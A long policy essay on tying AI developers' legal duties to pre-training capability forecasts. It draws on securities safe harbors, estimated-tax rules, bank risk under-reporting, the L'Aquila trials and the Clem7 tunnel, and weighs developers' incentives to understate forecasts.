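There is decent evidence on how the 1995 law changed forecasting. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical firms. After the law passed, more of these firms issued forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was greater for firms at greater risk of a lawsuit, which suggests the new protection was at least part of the cause. The forecasts did not become significantly less accurate or more slanted.

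Stanford Business School (1998) describes an earlier version of the study, which compared 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. It found that managers also gave more detail after the law passed, such as narrower ranges for expected earnings. An early review by staff at the SEC, the American securities regulator, had found little change, and the staff thought companies were still reluctant to disclose much more. The later study is more convincing because it counted forecasts and related the increase to each firm's legal risk.

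Warnings may also encourage forecasts. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) found that when regulators required companies to list their risks, those that had not done so before became more willing to make qualitative statements about the future. For AI, though, a qualitative statement such as "we expect a much stronger model" is the least useful kind of forecast.

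These results are encouraging for supporters of safe harbors, since critics had predicted that executives would use the 1995 law to stretch the truth. But earnings forecasts are easier to check than capability forecasts, because the company soon reports its actual earnings. A forecast of a 10% chance that a model will have a dangerous capability is consistent with either outcome, so a developer could skew such forecasts for years before anyone could be sure. The 1995 law also hasn't ended lawsuits over projections. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, describes both the projections and the suits as routine.

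### Where Congress withheld protection

When Congress created the safe harbor in 1995, it excluded forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public, or a tender offer, in which a bidder asks shareholders to sell their shares. It also excluded companies that issue "penny stock" (very cheap shares) and companies that, in the previous three years, have been convicted of certain offenses or come under certain anti-fraud orders. In many of these cases, investors know little about the forecaster, or the forecaster has an unusually strong reason to mislead them. An AI developer that can save $30 million with a low forecast also has an unusually strong reason to mislead.

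In October 2026, Anthropic made a capability forecast in the preliminary prospectus for its IPO. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that about 90 of the roughly 300 pages cover risks. Anthropic told investors that "future models are expected to demonstrate" capabilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. The 1995 safe harbor excludes statements made in IPOs, so it would not seem to protect this forecast.

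Anthropic's shares have since begun trading on the Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its later forecasts to investors can therefore qualify for the safe harbor if they meet the legal definition of a forward-looking statement, which includes financial projections, management's plans for products, and the assumptions behind either. A bare prediction that the next model will cross a threshold for hacking ability might not meet that definition.

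The prospectus also shows how vague warnings can be when lawyers write them to prevent lawsuits. Anthropic's sentence gives no date, probability or specific model, so it would be hard to prove wrong. According to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, the SEC's leaders think companies' lists of risks have become too long and defensive. An AI safe harbor that rewarded warnings would probably produce more vague, defensive ones.

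Investor documents could still help an AI regulator, because a company has reason to warn its shareholders of danger but to reassure its regulator. If the developer of the example run told investors that it expected its next model to have dangerous capabilities, then declared a 10% chance to the regulator, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

### What an approved forecasting procedure would contain

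A safe harbor for capability forecasts could combine the tax rules' demand for a documented method with the securities law's question of whether an executive knew the forecast was false. Unlike the securities law, it should never protect a forecast that the developer knew to be false, whatever warnings came with it. For the example run, the other conditions might be these:

| Step | Possible rule |
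|---|---|
| Methods | Apply at least three from an official list, such as extrapolating from small models, extending the trend in earlier models' test results, and polling forecasters inside and outside the company |
| Data | Use all relevant results up to two weeks before training, including those from models that only staff use, and attach a complete log of experiments |
| Later improvements | Add an allowance for post-training and better tools over the following year |
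| Final figure | Declare the median of the methods' answers, or a higher figure |
| Assumptions | State what must be true for the forecast to hold, and which warning signs would show that it isn't |
| Disagreement | Include any higher estimate from staff who worked on the forecast |
| Filing | Send everything to the regulator before training starts |
| Updates | Repeat the forecast if tests of a snapshot give results outside the expected range |
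| Loss of protection | Three years without the safe harbor for leaving out or falsifying evidence |

Several of these rules depart from the precedents on purpose. A tax inspector can wait 30 days for documents, but by then a training run might be a third of the way through, so the developer should file them at the start. The 1995 securities law imposes no duty to update a forecast, which would be a bad rule for a run that produces new evidence every few weeks. The three-year exclusion, however, follows the one for companies with recent securities violations.

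The procedure would make it harder for the developer that privately believes 40% to declare 10%. The developer would have to put its small-scale results and its researchers' estimates in the file, and these would presumably point to something near 40%. To declare the lower figure, it would have to omit or alter documents, which investigators could prove. A developer with a complete file and an honest 10% forecast would owe no fine if the model crossed the threshold, but it would have to add the missing safeguards immediately and could still be liable to anyone the model harmed.

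The rules are weaker against a developer whose management lets staff know not to write down high estimates, because the file would then be complete but misleading. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection would help, but a safe harbor that relies on documents will always reward companies that are careful about what they put in writing.

### Methods that go out of date

A regulator approves a method because it worked on past models, and the next model may be different. Suppose that a year before Mythos Preview, a regulator had approved two methods for predicting hacking ability: extending the trend in earlier test results, and checking the training plan for security tasks. A developer that carefully applied both to a similar model would have underestimated its hacking ability, and the safe harbor would have protected the developer from liability. Competitors using the same list would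 have made the same mistake with their own models.

A developer might also have a better forecasting method than those on the official list. The transfer-pricing rules require a company to compare its chosen method with the other listed methods, but not to show that it beats unlisted ones. Under the same rule, an AI developer could get a forecast of 40% from its own better method and still qualify for the safe harbor by using a listed method that gave 12%. The safe harbor should therefore cover only developers that file the results of every method they ran and explain why they set aside any higher forecast.

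The tax rules allow a company to use an unlisted method if it reasonably concludes that none of the listed methods is likely to give a reliable answer and documents that conclusion. A similar provision would let AI developers adopt better forecasting techniques without waiting for the regulator to approve them.

Approvals could also expire after a year, or as soon as a method produced a forecast that was far off at any company. But developers want a safe harbor mainly for its certainty, and a short list that keeps changing offers less of it. A fair compromise would protect a forecast if its method was approved when the developer used it, but require a new forecast if the approval ended during training. The regulator would need enough staff to keep reviewing the list, since regulators can let their methods go stale, as the agency that supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did when it never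 updated its models.

### Choosing the method that gives the lowest answer

If several methods are acceptable, a developer can try them all and report the lowest answer without making a single false statement. Suppose the true chance of crossing the threshold is 40%, and each method has a one-in-four chance of giving an answer below the 20% trigger. If the methods' errors are independent, the developer's chance of avoiding the $30 million of safeguards depends heavily on how much choice it has:

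| Rule | Chance of an answer below 20% | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| One method, fixed in advance | 25% | $7.5 million |
| Lowest of three methods | 58% | $17.3 million |
| Lowest of five methods | 76% | $22.9 million |
| Median of three methods | 16% | $4.7 million |

A developer that can choose freely among three methods passes if at least one gives an answer below 20%, which happens about 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). Under the median rule, it needs at least two answers below 20%, which happens about 16% of the time (3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³). Real methods would share some data, so their errors would tend to be correlated and the differences between these rules would be smaller.

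The tax regulations rely on judgement for this problem. A company must explain why it rejected other methods and may not arbitrarily pick an extreme result. A median is easier to enforce, but it can hide a useful warning. If two trend extrapolations give 10% and careful small-scale experiments give 60%, the experiments may well be right. The developer should have to respond to the 60% in writing even though its official forecast is 10%.

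Using the median also doesn't stop a developer from adjusting each method, for example by leaving out the small models that did unusually well. The regulator could limit this by fixing the main settings in advance and checking the experiment log. But it would be hard to fix all of those settings with three methods and a new type of model every year.

### How the estimated tax rule avoids a forecast

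This supervision is necessary because the developer still makes a forecast. The US rules on estimated tax show how a law can work without a forecast. Self-employed Americans, and others with income from which no employer withholds tax, must pay tax in four instalments during the year. They often don't know what they will earn, so they can't be sure how much to pay.

Under section 6654 of the U.S. tax code, people avoid a penalty if their payments reach 90% of this year's tax or 100% of last year's, whichever is less. If last year's adjusted gross income exceeded $150,000, the 100% becomes 110%. A cautious taxpayer can avoid the penalty by looking up last year's tax and paying the required percentage of it in four equal installments on time.

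A high earner whose tax rises from $40,000 to $100,000 can avoid an underpayment penalty by paying the smaller of 90% of this year's tax ($90,000) and 110% of last year's ($44,000) during the year. Four payments of $11,000 are therefore enough. The remaining $56,000 isn't due until the following April, even if the taxpayer knew in January that this would be a record year.

The penalty would have been modest anyway, because it works like interest on the late amount. Without the prior-year rule, each instalment would have been $11,500 short of the required $22,500. At an interest rate of 7%, the penalty would have been about $2,100.

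The law treats some taxpayers differently. Farmers and fishermen, whose incomes are hard to predict, can make a single payment the following January, which needs to cover only two-thirds of the year's tax. People who earn most of their income late in the year can base each instalment on what they have earned so far.

Large corporations, those with taxable income of at least $1 million in any of the previous three years, get much less help under Section 6655 of the U.S. Code. They may base only their first instalment on last year's tax, and must make up the difference in their second. If a corporation's tax rises from $40 million to $100 million, it can pay $10 million in April instead of $25 million, but it then owes $40 million in June. Congress evidently expected large companies to make a serious estimate of the current year's tax. A company that can spend $500 million on a training run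 would have difficulty justifying a request for gentler treatment.

### Using the previous model as a proxy

For AI, a safe harbor of this kind would protect a developer that prepares for at least its previous model's measured capability plus a set margin. Suppose a hacking test is scored from 0 to 100, and any model that will score 70 or more needs the early safeguards, which cost $30 million. The developer's previous model scored 50, and the law sets the margin at 10 points. The developer must then prepare for a score of 60, which requires none of those safeguards. If the new model scores 75, the developer has still complied with the law.

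A safe harbor based on the previous model's score is attractive because the developer's belief has no legal effect, so nobody has to find out what it was. The developer can keep its 40% estimate private and gains nothing by calling it 19%. The regulator can verify the score by testing the previous model, which already exists. SB 1047's comparison with existing models was harder to apply because it still required a forecast of the planned model.

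The rule should define "previous model" to include models that only staff use. New companies are a further problem because they have no previous model. In tax law, most individuals who owed nothing last year face no penalty this year, while a corporation that owed nothing can't use last year's tax as its target. An AI law should follow the corporate rule and require a new developer to use a competitor's model as its baseline or produce a forecast.

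Developers could also try to keep the baseline low. If a company tests its previous model half-heartedly and gets a score of 45 instead of 50, it has to prepare for a score of only 55 next time. Independent testing would reduce this risk.

### Where the tax analogy breaks down

The government loses little when a taxpayer relies on last year's figure. The high earner pays the missing $56,000 in April, and the government has lost only the use of the money for a few months. A developer can't make up for missing safeguards this way. If a thief copies the model in March, better security in June won't bring the copy back. The developer can still pay the $30 million, but it will be too late to provide the protection the law was meant to ensure.

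Last year's tax is also a poor guide when income rises quickly. The taxpayer in the example paid only 44% of the real bill during the year. An AI rule with the same structure would give the most leeway to the developer whose model had improved the most, which is the developer it is most important for the law to cover. Mythos Preview improved faster than Anthropic's earlier trend, so a margin based on that trend would have been too small.

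*New rules for estimated tax payments* reports that legislators came to see the prior-year rule as a loophole because it let people with growing incomes postpone their tax. They also wanted money for longer unemployment benefits, and in 1991 they restricted the rule. The limits applied to certain people with incomes above $75,000 who had recently paid estimated tax (IRS, 1992). These people lost the prior-year option if their income had risen by $40,000 or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Tax Law Removes Complicated 1991 Rule* (1993).

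The restriction defeated much of the safe harbor's purpose, because people still had to predict whether their income would rise that much to know whether they qualified. Two years later Congress replaced the restriction with the 110% rule. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand told the Los Angeles Times that the new rule was simpler because it depended on the previous year's income instead of the current year's.

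A legislature regulating AI would face the same choice with more at stake. It could deny the safe harbor to any model likely to improve sharply, but then someone would have to forecast the improvement, and the developer would again have a reason to understate it. Or it could set a larger margin. A margin of 20 points would require safeguards for the example run, since 50 plus 20 reaches the threshold of 70. It would also cost $30 million for a developer whose next model rises only from 50 to 55. If most new models gain 5 to 15 points and an occasional one gains 30, a small margin would miss the model that matters most, and a margin large enough to catch it would burden nearly every developer approaching the threshold.

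One way to limit the damage is to adapt the rule for large corporations. The previous model's score could determine only the safeguards at the start of training, like a first instalment. The developer would then have to test an early snapshot and strengthen its safeguards to match the result. This would shorten the period of weak protection from the whole run to perhaps the first few weeks. It works best for measures a developer can introduce quickly, such as restricting which employees can use the model, and less well for slower ones, such as building a more secure data centre.

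A legislature could also combine the proxy with a documented forecast. Tax law lets people pay the lower of two figures, which makes sense because the government will collect the rest in April. For AI, the higher figure would be safer, so a developer would have to prepare for the greater of its own forecast and the previous model's score plus the margin. The forecast could then reveal a sharp improvement that the proxy would miss, and the proxy would set a minimum in case the forecast was far too low. But in the example run, a previous score of 50 plus a margin of 10 would not trigger any safeguards, so the developer would still save $30 million by understating its forecast to keep it below the threshold.

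## The case against tying legal duties to forecasts

Sceptics would give forecasts no legal effect, so that developers have no reason to understate them. Duties could instead depend on the previous model's score, the computing power of the planned training run, the size of the company, or tests of the finished model.

### Triggers based on compute

A compute threshold is easy to check before training and needs no judgement of capability. The burden it places on harmless models, which is the usual complaint, may matter less than it seems.

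Early safeguards that cost $30 million are worth buying if the chance that a model will be dangerous, multiplied by the average loss they would prevent if it is, exceeds $30 million. A 20% trigger is therefore right only if that average loss is $150 million. If the theft of a dangerous model would instead cause $10 billion of damage, and the safeguards cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points, they would prevent an average of $1 billion of damage when a model is dangerous. They would then be worth buying for any training run with more than a 3% chance of producing a dangerous model. If most frontier runs are above 3%, a rule that covers all of them wastes little money.

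This argument still depends on training compute to identify roughly the right runs, and compute is becoming a less reliable guide. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason before answering. It did better on many tasks when it spent more compute on its answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

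Even compute is not always easy to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model's total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or the part of a run that fails and has to be restarted. Suppose a developer uses 0.85 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to generate data for it. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ if the data generation counts and 0.85 × 10²⁶ if it doesn't, so whether a 10²⁶ threshold covers the model depends on the accounting rule. Two states with the same threshold but different accounting rules could disagree about whether the model is covered.

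Choosing the threshold also involves a forecast. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research identified 10²⁶ FLOP as the point where models become dangerous. SB 1047's supporters meant it as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, makes the forecast more explicit. An official in the Commerce Department would set the thresholds to cover only the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk". Because the bill requires reviews only every two years, the official would be predicting the abilities of models that nobody has designed yet. The bill also lets the official raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to act if a better algorithm made dangerous models possible with less compute.

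One remedy is to adjust the compute figure for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler discuss this measure, called effective compute, among the alternatives to a raw total. But if the algorithm is new, the developer still has to forecast how much it will help at full scale, and the developer benefits from a low forecast because it could keep the run under the threshold.

### Triggers based on the company

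Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. A developer might come under their regime once it spends a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They argue that some of the most important precautions, such as protecting new algorithms from theft and watching for insiders who might sabotage safety systems, aren't specific to any one model. They also expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when those properties are hardest to measure, so a law that applied only after someone identified them would take effect late. A company's spending is known by then, and only about five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

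The FRONTIER Act combines its compute threshold with company size. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years and had revenue above $50 million. The developer of the example run would easily qualify as large, since it would spend about $5 billion on research computing if its budget resembled OpenAI's in 2024. The spending and revenue thresholds rise to $10 billion and $5 billion for a "very large" developer, which must hire a licensed outside body to assess its precautions.

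The bill would bar a large developer from developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This is one of the few duties in recent American bills that clearly apply before training, but the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The bill's ban on knowingly false statements applies only to the reports that developers publish when they release a model, so it would not cover a dishonest forecast filed before training.

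Company size determines which developers have duties, but not how much they must do for each training run. Suppose a developer trains four large models a year, and early safeguards for all four would cost $120 million. If only one model is likely to be dangerous, the company will ask for lighter duties on the other three, and someone will have to predict which one is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the duties should be strict or light.

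The FRONTIER Act relies partly on forecasts. Developers would have to explain how they use a third party to assess the risk that their capability thresholds "will be exceeded". An outside body would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill doesn't require a numerical forecast before training, but making these judgements about a future model requires some view of what it will be able to do.

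A threshold based on past spending can also miss a new company with a cheap method. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated AI research might produce designs that need much less training compute, which would weaken compute thresholds. Such designs might also let a company below the spending threshold build a dangerous model. Whoever sets that threshold is predicting that this won't happen soon.

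### Rules based on tests of the finished model

A test-based rule applies only once there is a model to examine. If a developer and an outside evaluator disagree about what the model can do, they can repeat the test. A House draft from June 2026 took this approach, relying entirely on private audits after training, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Anthropic proposed its own version in a confidential draft bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, outside evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of $1 billion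 or 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describes the company's draft bill as a translation of its Advanced AI Framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), would require large developers to test their models, publish a risk report every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. It would not require a capability forecast before training, though it would require security across the whole development environment, including the systems used for training. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises most of the draft bill but calls its provisions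 on company security good.

Anthropic's framework says this security should be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". If someone steals a half-trained model, the consequences depend partly on what the thief could do with it after finishing the training. A low forecast can therefore justify weaker security, as it can under the EU code, even though the regime appears to be based on tests.

The draft's blocking rule requires a prediction that someone will soon use a model to cause $1 billion of damage. A test can show that the model is able to write a working cyberattack, but it can't show that this damage will follow, because that also depends on attackers and on their targets' defences. Hashim reports that the court would decide this without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and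 the public. Mowshowitz argues that some of the possible harms are irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Cimino agrees that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The act would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. The institute's summary mentions no duty before training. Testing before use is still better than testing before release, because it should also cover models that only a developer's own staff use, like the early version of Mythos Preview.

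Neither kind of test protects a model while it is still training. A ban would also give developers a reason to forecast even if the law didn't require it. A company that spends $500 million on a model it can't legally use has lost most of that money, so it will want an estimate of the model's capabilities before it starts training. Without a legal requirement, though, the regulator wouldn't see that estimate.

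### Vague terms, compelled opinions and hindsight

Sceptics also object that a law punishing people for predictions could be too vague. In the United States, courts can strike down a penalty if the law doesn't make clear what it forbids. A developer that must predict whether its model will "significantly help" an attacker could fairly complain that the standard is unclear, since Anthropic struggled to answer that question about a finished model. But a test-based law that uses the same words has the same problem. In both cases, the solution is to name the tests and passing scores in advance. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil penalties than in criminal ones, which is a reason to prefer fines to a perjury charge like SB 1047's.

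A duty to forecast could also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits what American governments can make companies say. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, a state has considerable freedom to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, but a forecast is an opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California rule that made online businesses report on how their products might harm children. The court objected that the rule forced companies to give opinions, even though the reports would have gone only to the state.

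That case concerned children's exposure to online content, so courts might treat a forecast of hacking ability differently. A legislature could still avoid the problem by requiring developers to report facts, such as test scores and experiment logs, and leaving the forecast to the regulator. Or it could require a forecast only from developers that want an exemption, as SB 1047 did.

Hindsight bias is harder to avoid. In a 1995 experiment by the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about three quarters of the people who judged a flood risk in advance thought it too small to justify extra precautions. Among people who knew the flood had happened, a majority found it negligent not to have taken them. A court that judges a 10% forecast after the model has crossed the threshold is in the same position as the second group. One remedy is to have outside experts grade the developer's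 evidence and reasoning before the test results are in, or without seeing them. For a model as famous as Mythos Preview, this would work only if the experts had graded the forecast before the model's release.

### The L'Aquila trials

Finally, sceptics object that experts will stop giving forecasts if they can be taken to court over a wrong one. The usual example is L'Aquila, Italy, where small earthquakes had continued for months when a government commission on major risks met on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

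In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and one government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports that the court held them responsible for underestimating the risk and giving residents the false impression that they had nothing to fear. The sentences were two years longer than the prosecutor had requested, according to Physics World.

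The trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted the scientists because he thought they had been careless. He wrote that he did not blame them for failing to predict the earthquake. According to Science Chronicle (2016), he blamed them for not properly analysing the threat from the tremors and for ignoring a 1995 paper that expected a major earthquake in L'Aquila by 2015.

In November 2014 an appeal court cleared all six scientists. It upheld the conviction of Bernardo De Bernardinis, then deputy head of the civil protection department, but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. On 20 November 2015 Italy's highest court confirmed that the scientists had committed no crime, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. De Bernardinis's conviction stood, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports. Prosecutors had argued that his reassurances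 persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake. Science Chronicle says the scientists had clearly raised the possibility of a major earthquake, and that his public message was more reassuring than their assessment.

Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter* reports a warning from international bodies that the risk of litigation might deter scientists from advising governments, or even from assessing earthquake risk. The concern is plausible, but the warning isn't evidence that any scientists were deterred. The acquittals only partly ease this concern, because the final one came more than six years after the earthquake.

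An AI law could avoid much of this by fining the company, protecting researchers who give honest estimates, and holding executives personally accountable if they override those estimates. The Italian courts reached a similar result. The law's effect would also depend on which errors it punished. An adviser who risks prosecution only for failing to warn has a reason to exaggerate the danger, whereas an AI developer gains by understating it.

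## Would developers forecast low?

Many rules in these proposals, from sealed filings to complete experiment logs, are meant to stop developers from skewing their forecasts. If developers would forecast honestly anyway, much of that effort is wasted. There is almost no direct evidence on whether they would, because the EU is the only place where a capability forecast can remove a developer's legal duties, and that rule is new. The best available evidence is a calculation of what a developer stands to gain and the record of other companies whose forecasts serve their own interests.

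### When shading pays

A developer gains by forecasting low if the duties it avoids would cost more than the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance that the model crosses the threshold, times the chance that the state then punishes the developer, times the size of the penalty. The first chance is the developer's private estimate, not the figure it declares. It is included because people have little reason to investigate a forecast if the model stays below the threshold.

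For the example run, the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at $50 million. With a 40% chance of crossing, the expected penalty is at most 0.4 × $50 million = $20 million, even if the state punishes every shaded forecast that turns out too low. Shading saves the developer $30 million, which is more than the expected penalty.

That assumes the developer never buys the safeguards. If it has to buy them late whenever the model crosses the threshold, as SB 1047's good-faith error rule would have required, forecasting low saves only $18 million on average. Forecasting low is then profitable unless punishment is at least 90% likely, and prosecutors are unlikely to succeed that often if they must prove what a company privately believed.

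SB 1047's cap for later violations, $150 million here, raises the largest expected penalty to $60 million. Punishing half of the shaded misses would then be enough if the developer avoids the duties altogether, or 30% if it only postpones the duties. But the higher cap applies only to a developer that has already broken the law.

The result also depends on how likely the developer thinks a crossing is. This table gives the lowest chance of punishment at which shading stops paying:

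| Real belief | $50 million, duties avoided | $50 million, duties postponed | $150 million, duties avoided | $150 million, duties postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Shading always pays | Shading always pays | 80% | 60% |
| 40% | Shading always pays | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 75% | 15% | 25% | 5% |

A fine deters a developer least when it privately puts the chance of crossing the threshold just above the 20% trigger, because the model will probably stay below the threshold and nobody will discover the lie.

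The calculation leaves out several risks of lying. An officer who signs a false certificate risks a perjury charge, which the company can't settle with money. If someone steals the model and uses it in an attack, the victims may sue. A company that spends $5 billion a year on research computing may also decide that $30 million isn't worth a scandal.

Delay could matter more than any of these, because SB 1047 would have kept a hazardous model out of use until its developer had adequate safeguards in place. If the example model would earn $100 million a month, a 40% chance of losing one month costs $40 million on average, which is more than the safeguards cost. The developer would bear that cost even if no one proved it had lied, but honest developers would bear it too.

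Other omitted factors make a low forecast more attractive. Early safeguards can slow research by restricting which employees may use the model, so avoiding them may be worth far more than $30 million to a company racing a rival. Fines also tend to come years later.

### Banks that estimate their own risks

Large banks report estimates of their own risks to regulators, who use them to decide how much capital the banks must hold. A low estimate saves a bank money, just as a low forecast does for an AI developer.

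A bank estimates a daily loss that its trading desk should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators count the days when the loss is larger, which are called exceptions. A bank with five or more exceptions in a year faces closer scrutiny and can have to hold more capital. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes the same trade-off that appears in the shading condition. A bank that reports too little risk can hold less capital today but may have to hold more later.

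The data cover 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Accurate estimates would have produced an average of 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The actual average was 0.54, which gives no sign of under-reporting. Under-reporting appears when a bank is short of equity (the shareholders' stake). A bank had 1.17 more exceptions in a quarter if its equity was one standard deviation lower at the start.

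Struggling banks might simply have had worse models, especially in the financial crisis. Begley and colleagues allow for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. They also find that banks just above the five-exception line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank that has crossed the line already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another exception. Banks just above the line may also have worse models, but a difference of one or two past exceptions is probably too small to explain a fivefold difference in the next quarter.

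German banks are an even closer comparison. From 2007, large banks could use their own estimates of a borrower's chance of default to set their capital requirements. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years some estimates affected capital requirements and others didn't. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared estimates for the same firm in the same year and found that they were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements.

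The banks did not seem to believe these lower figures. They charged similar or higher interest on these loans, and losses on them were no lower. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's chance of default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used reports from 15 banks on nearly 15,000 such loans and credit lines. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same borrower, by as much as one percentage point. The pattern also held within a single bank as its capital rose and fell, which suggests that these banks were not just less cautious by nature. It was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less.

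These studies are good evidence that some companies shade their estimates when a regulator relies on them, and that they do it more when money is tight. It is harder to tell how large the effect would be in AI. A developer that shaded a 40% belief by as much as the German banks did would declare 28% to 31% and still have to pay for the safeguards. Shading on that scale would help only developers whose real belief was between 20% and about 28%. But a bank gains a little from every small reduction, while an AI developer gains nothing until its forecast drops below 20%, when it saves the whole $30 million, so it has a reason to shade heavily or not at all.

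Bank supervisors also have far more chances to catch a bad estimate than AI regulators would. A trading desk's estimate is tested about 63 times a quarter, and banks still under-reported their risk.

### Railways, roads and the Clem7 tunnel

People who want to build a railway gain from a high passenger forecast because it makes the line easier to fund. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecasts with first-year traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Excluding two unusual German lines, rail forecasts were too high by an average of 106%, so fewer than half of the expected passengers turned up. Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20%, but some were too high and others too low. Actual road traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast.

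Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that rail promoters compete harder for public money than road promoters and so have more reason to exaggerate. When they gathered explanations for forecasting errors from project managers and researchers, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for rail but not a main one for roads. People's accounts of their own mistakes are weak evidence, but this explanation is somewhat more believable because it is unflattering.

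Cost forecasts are too low on average, which also helps to get projects approved. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) puts the average error at 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads.

The Clem7, a toll tunnel in Brisbane, became a legal test of a private traffic forecast. AECOM, the engineering company that made the forecast, says its client raised about A$700 million from investors in 2006 and borrowed another A$1.4 billion (AECOM, 2016). *Tunnels And Toll-Roads* (Bacon, 2016) reports that AECOM forecast more than 60,000 vehicles a day within a month of opening and 90,000 after six months. Five months after the tunnel opened in 2010, it carried 27,000 a day, even though the toll was less than half the planned charge. The tunnel company collapsed in February 2011.

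Emails that emerged in the lawsuits suggest that AECOM's staff had doubts. They had prepared a "base" forecast and a lower one, which one planner considered more realistic. When he asked that investors see both, a banker on the project replied that the lower figures would "only serve to confuse" them. Another AECOM forecaster later wrote that the project's backers had pushed each assumption as far in their favour as they could while it was "still in the plausible range".

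That last remark is the most useful for a legislature. A forecaster who picks the most convenient plausible value for each of ten assumptions can reach an implausible total without stating anything false. Similarly, a developer could pick whichever approved method gives the lowest forecast. But slanting can't explain the whole error, since Bacon notes that even the lower forecast was far above the actual traffic.

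No court decided whether AECOM had misled anyone. In 2015 AECOM paid US$205 million to settle with the tunnel company's receivers and one of its lenders. In 2016 the Federal Court of Australia approved a further A$121 million settlement for 696 investors (*Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)*), who had alleged that AECOM lacked reasonable grounds for its forecast and left out material information. The investors' law firm, Maurice Blackburn, says the second settlement involved no admission of fault.

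The first settlement, about A$280 million, was roughly a hundred times the A$2.7 million AECOM received for the traffic modelling. But it came nine years after the forecast, and AECOM told its shareholders that the settlement had no material impact on the company's results. Infra PPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road* reports that AECOM decided to stop forecasting toll-road traffic in Australia. This is firmer evidence that liability can drive forecasters away than the warnings after the L'Aquila trials.

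### What AI developers have done so far

The closest evidence on AI is about how developers count cost and compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 had partly learned from. A narrow count like this could keep a model under a legal threshold. There is no sign that DeepSeek was trying to avoid a threshold, though, and reporting a low cost was good publicity.

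Developers have also argued for narrow counts in general. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended excluding repeated computations and discarded branches of a project. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers leave out large parts of their work. The recommendation favours the companies that made it, but it is a defensible way to count, so it is weak evidence about their honesty.

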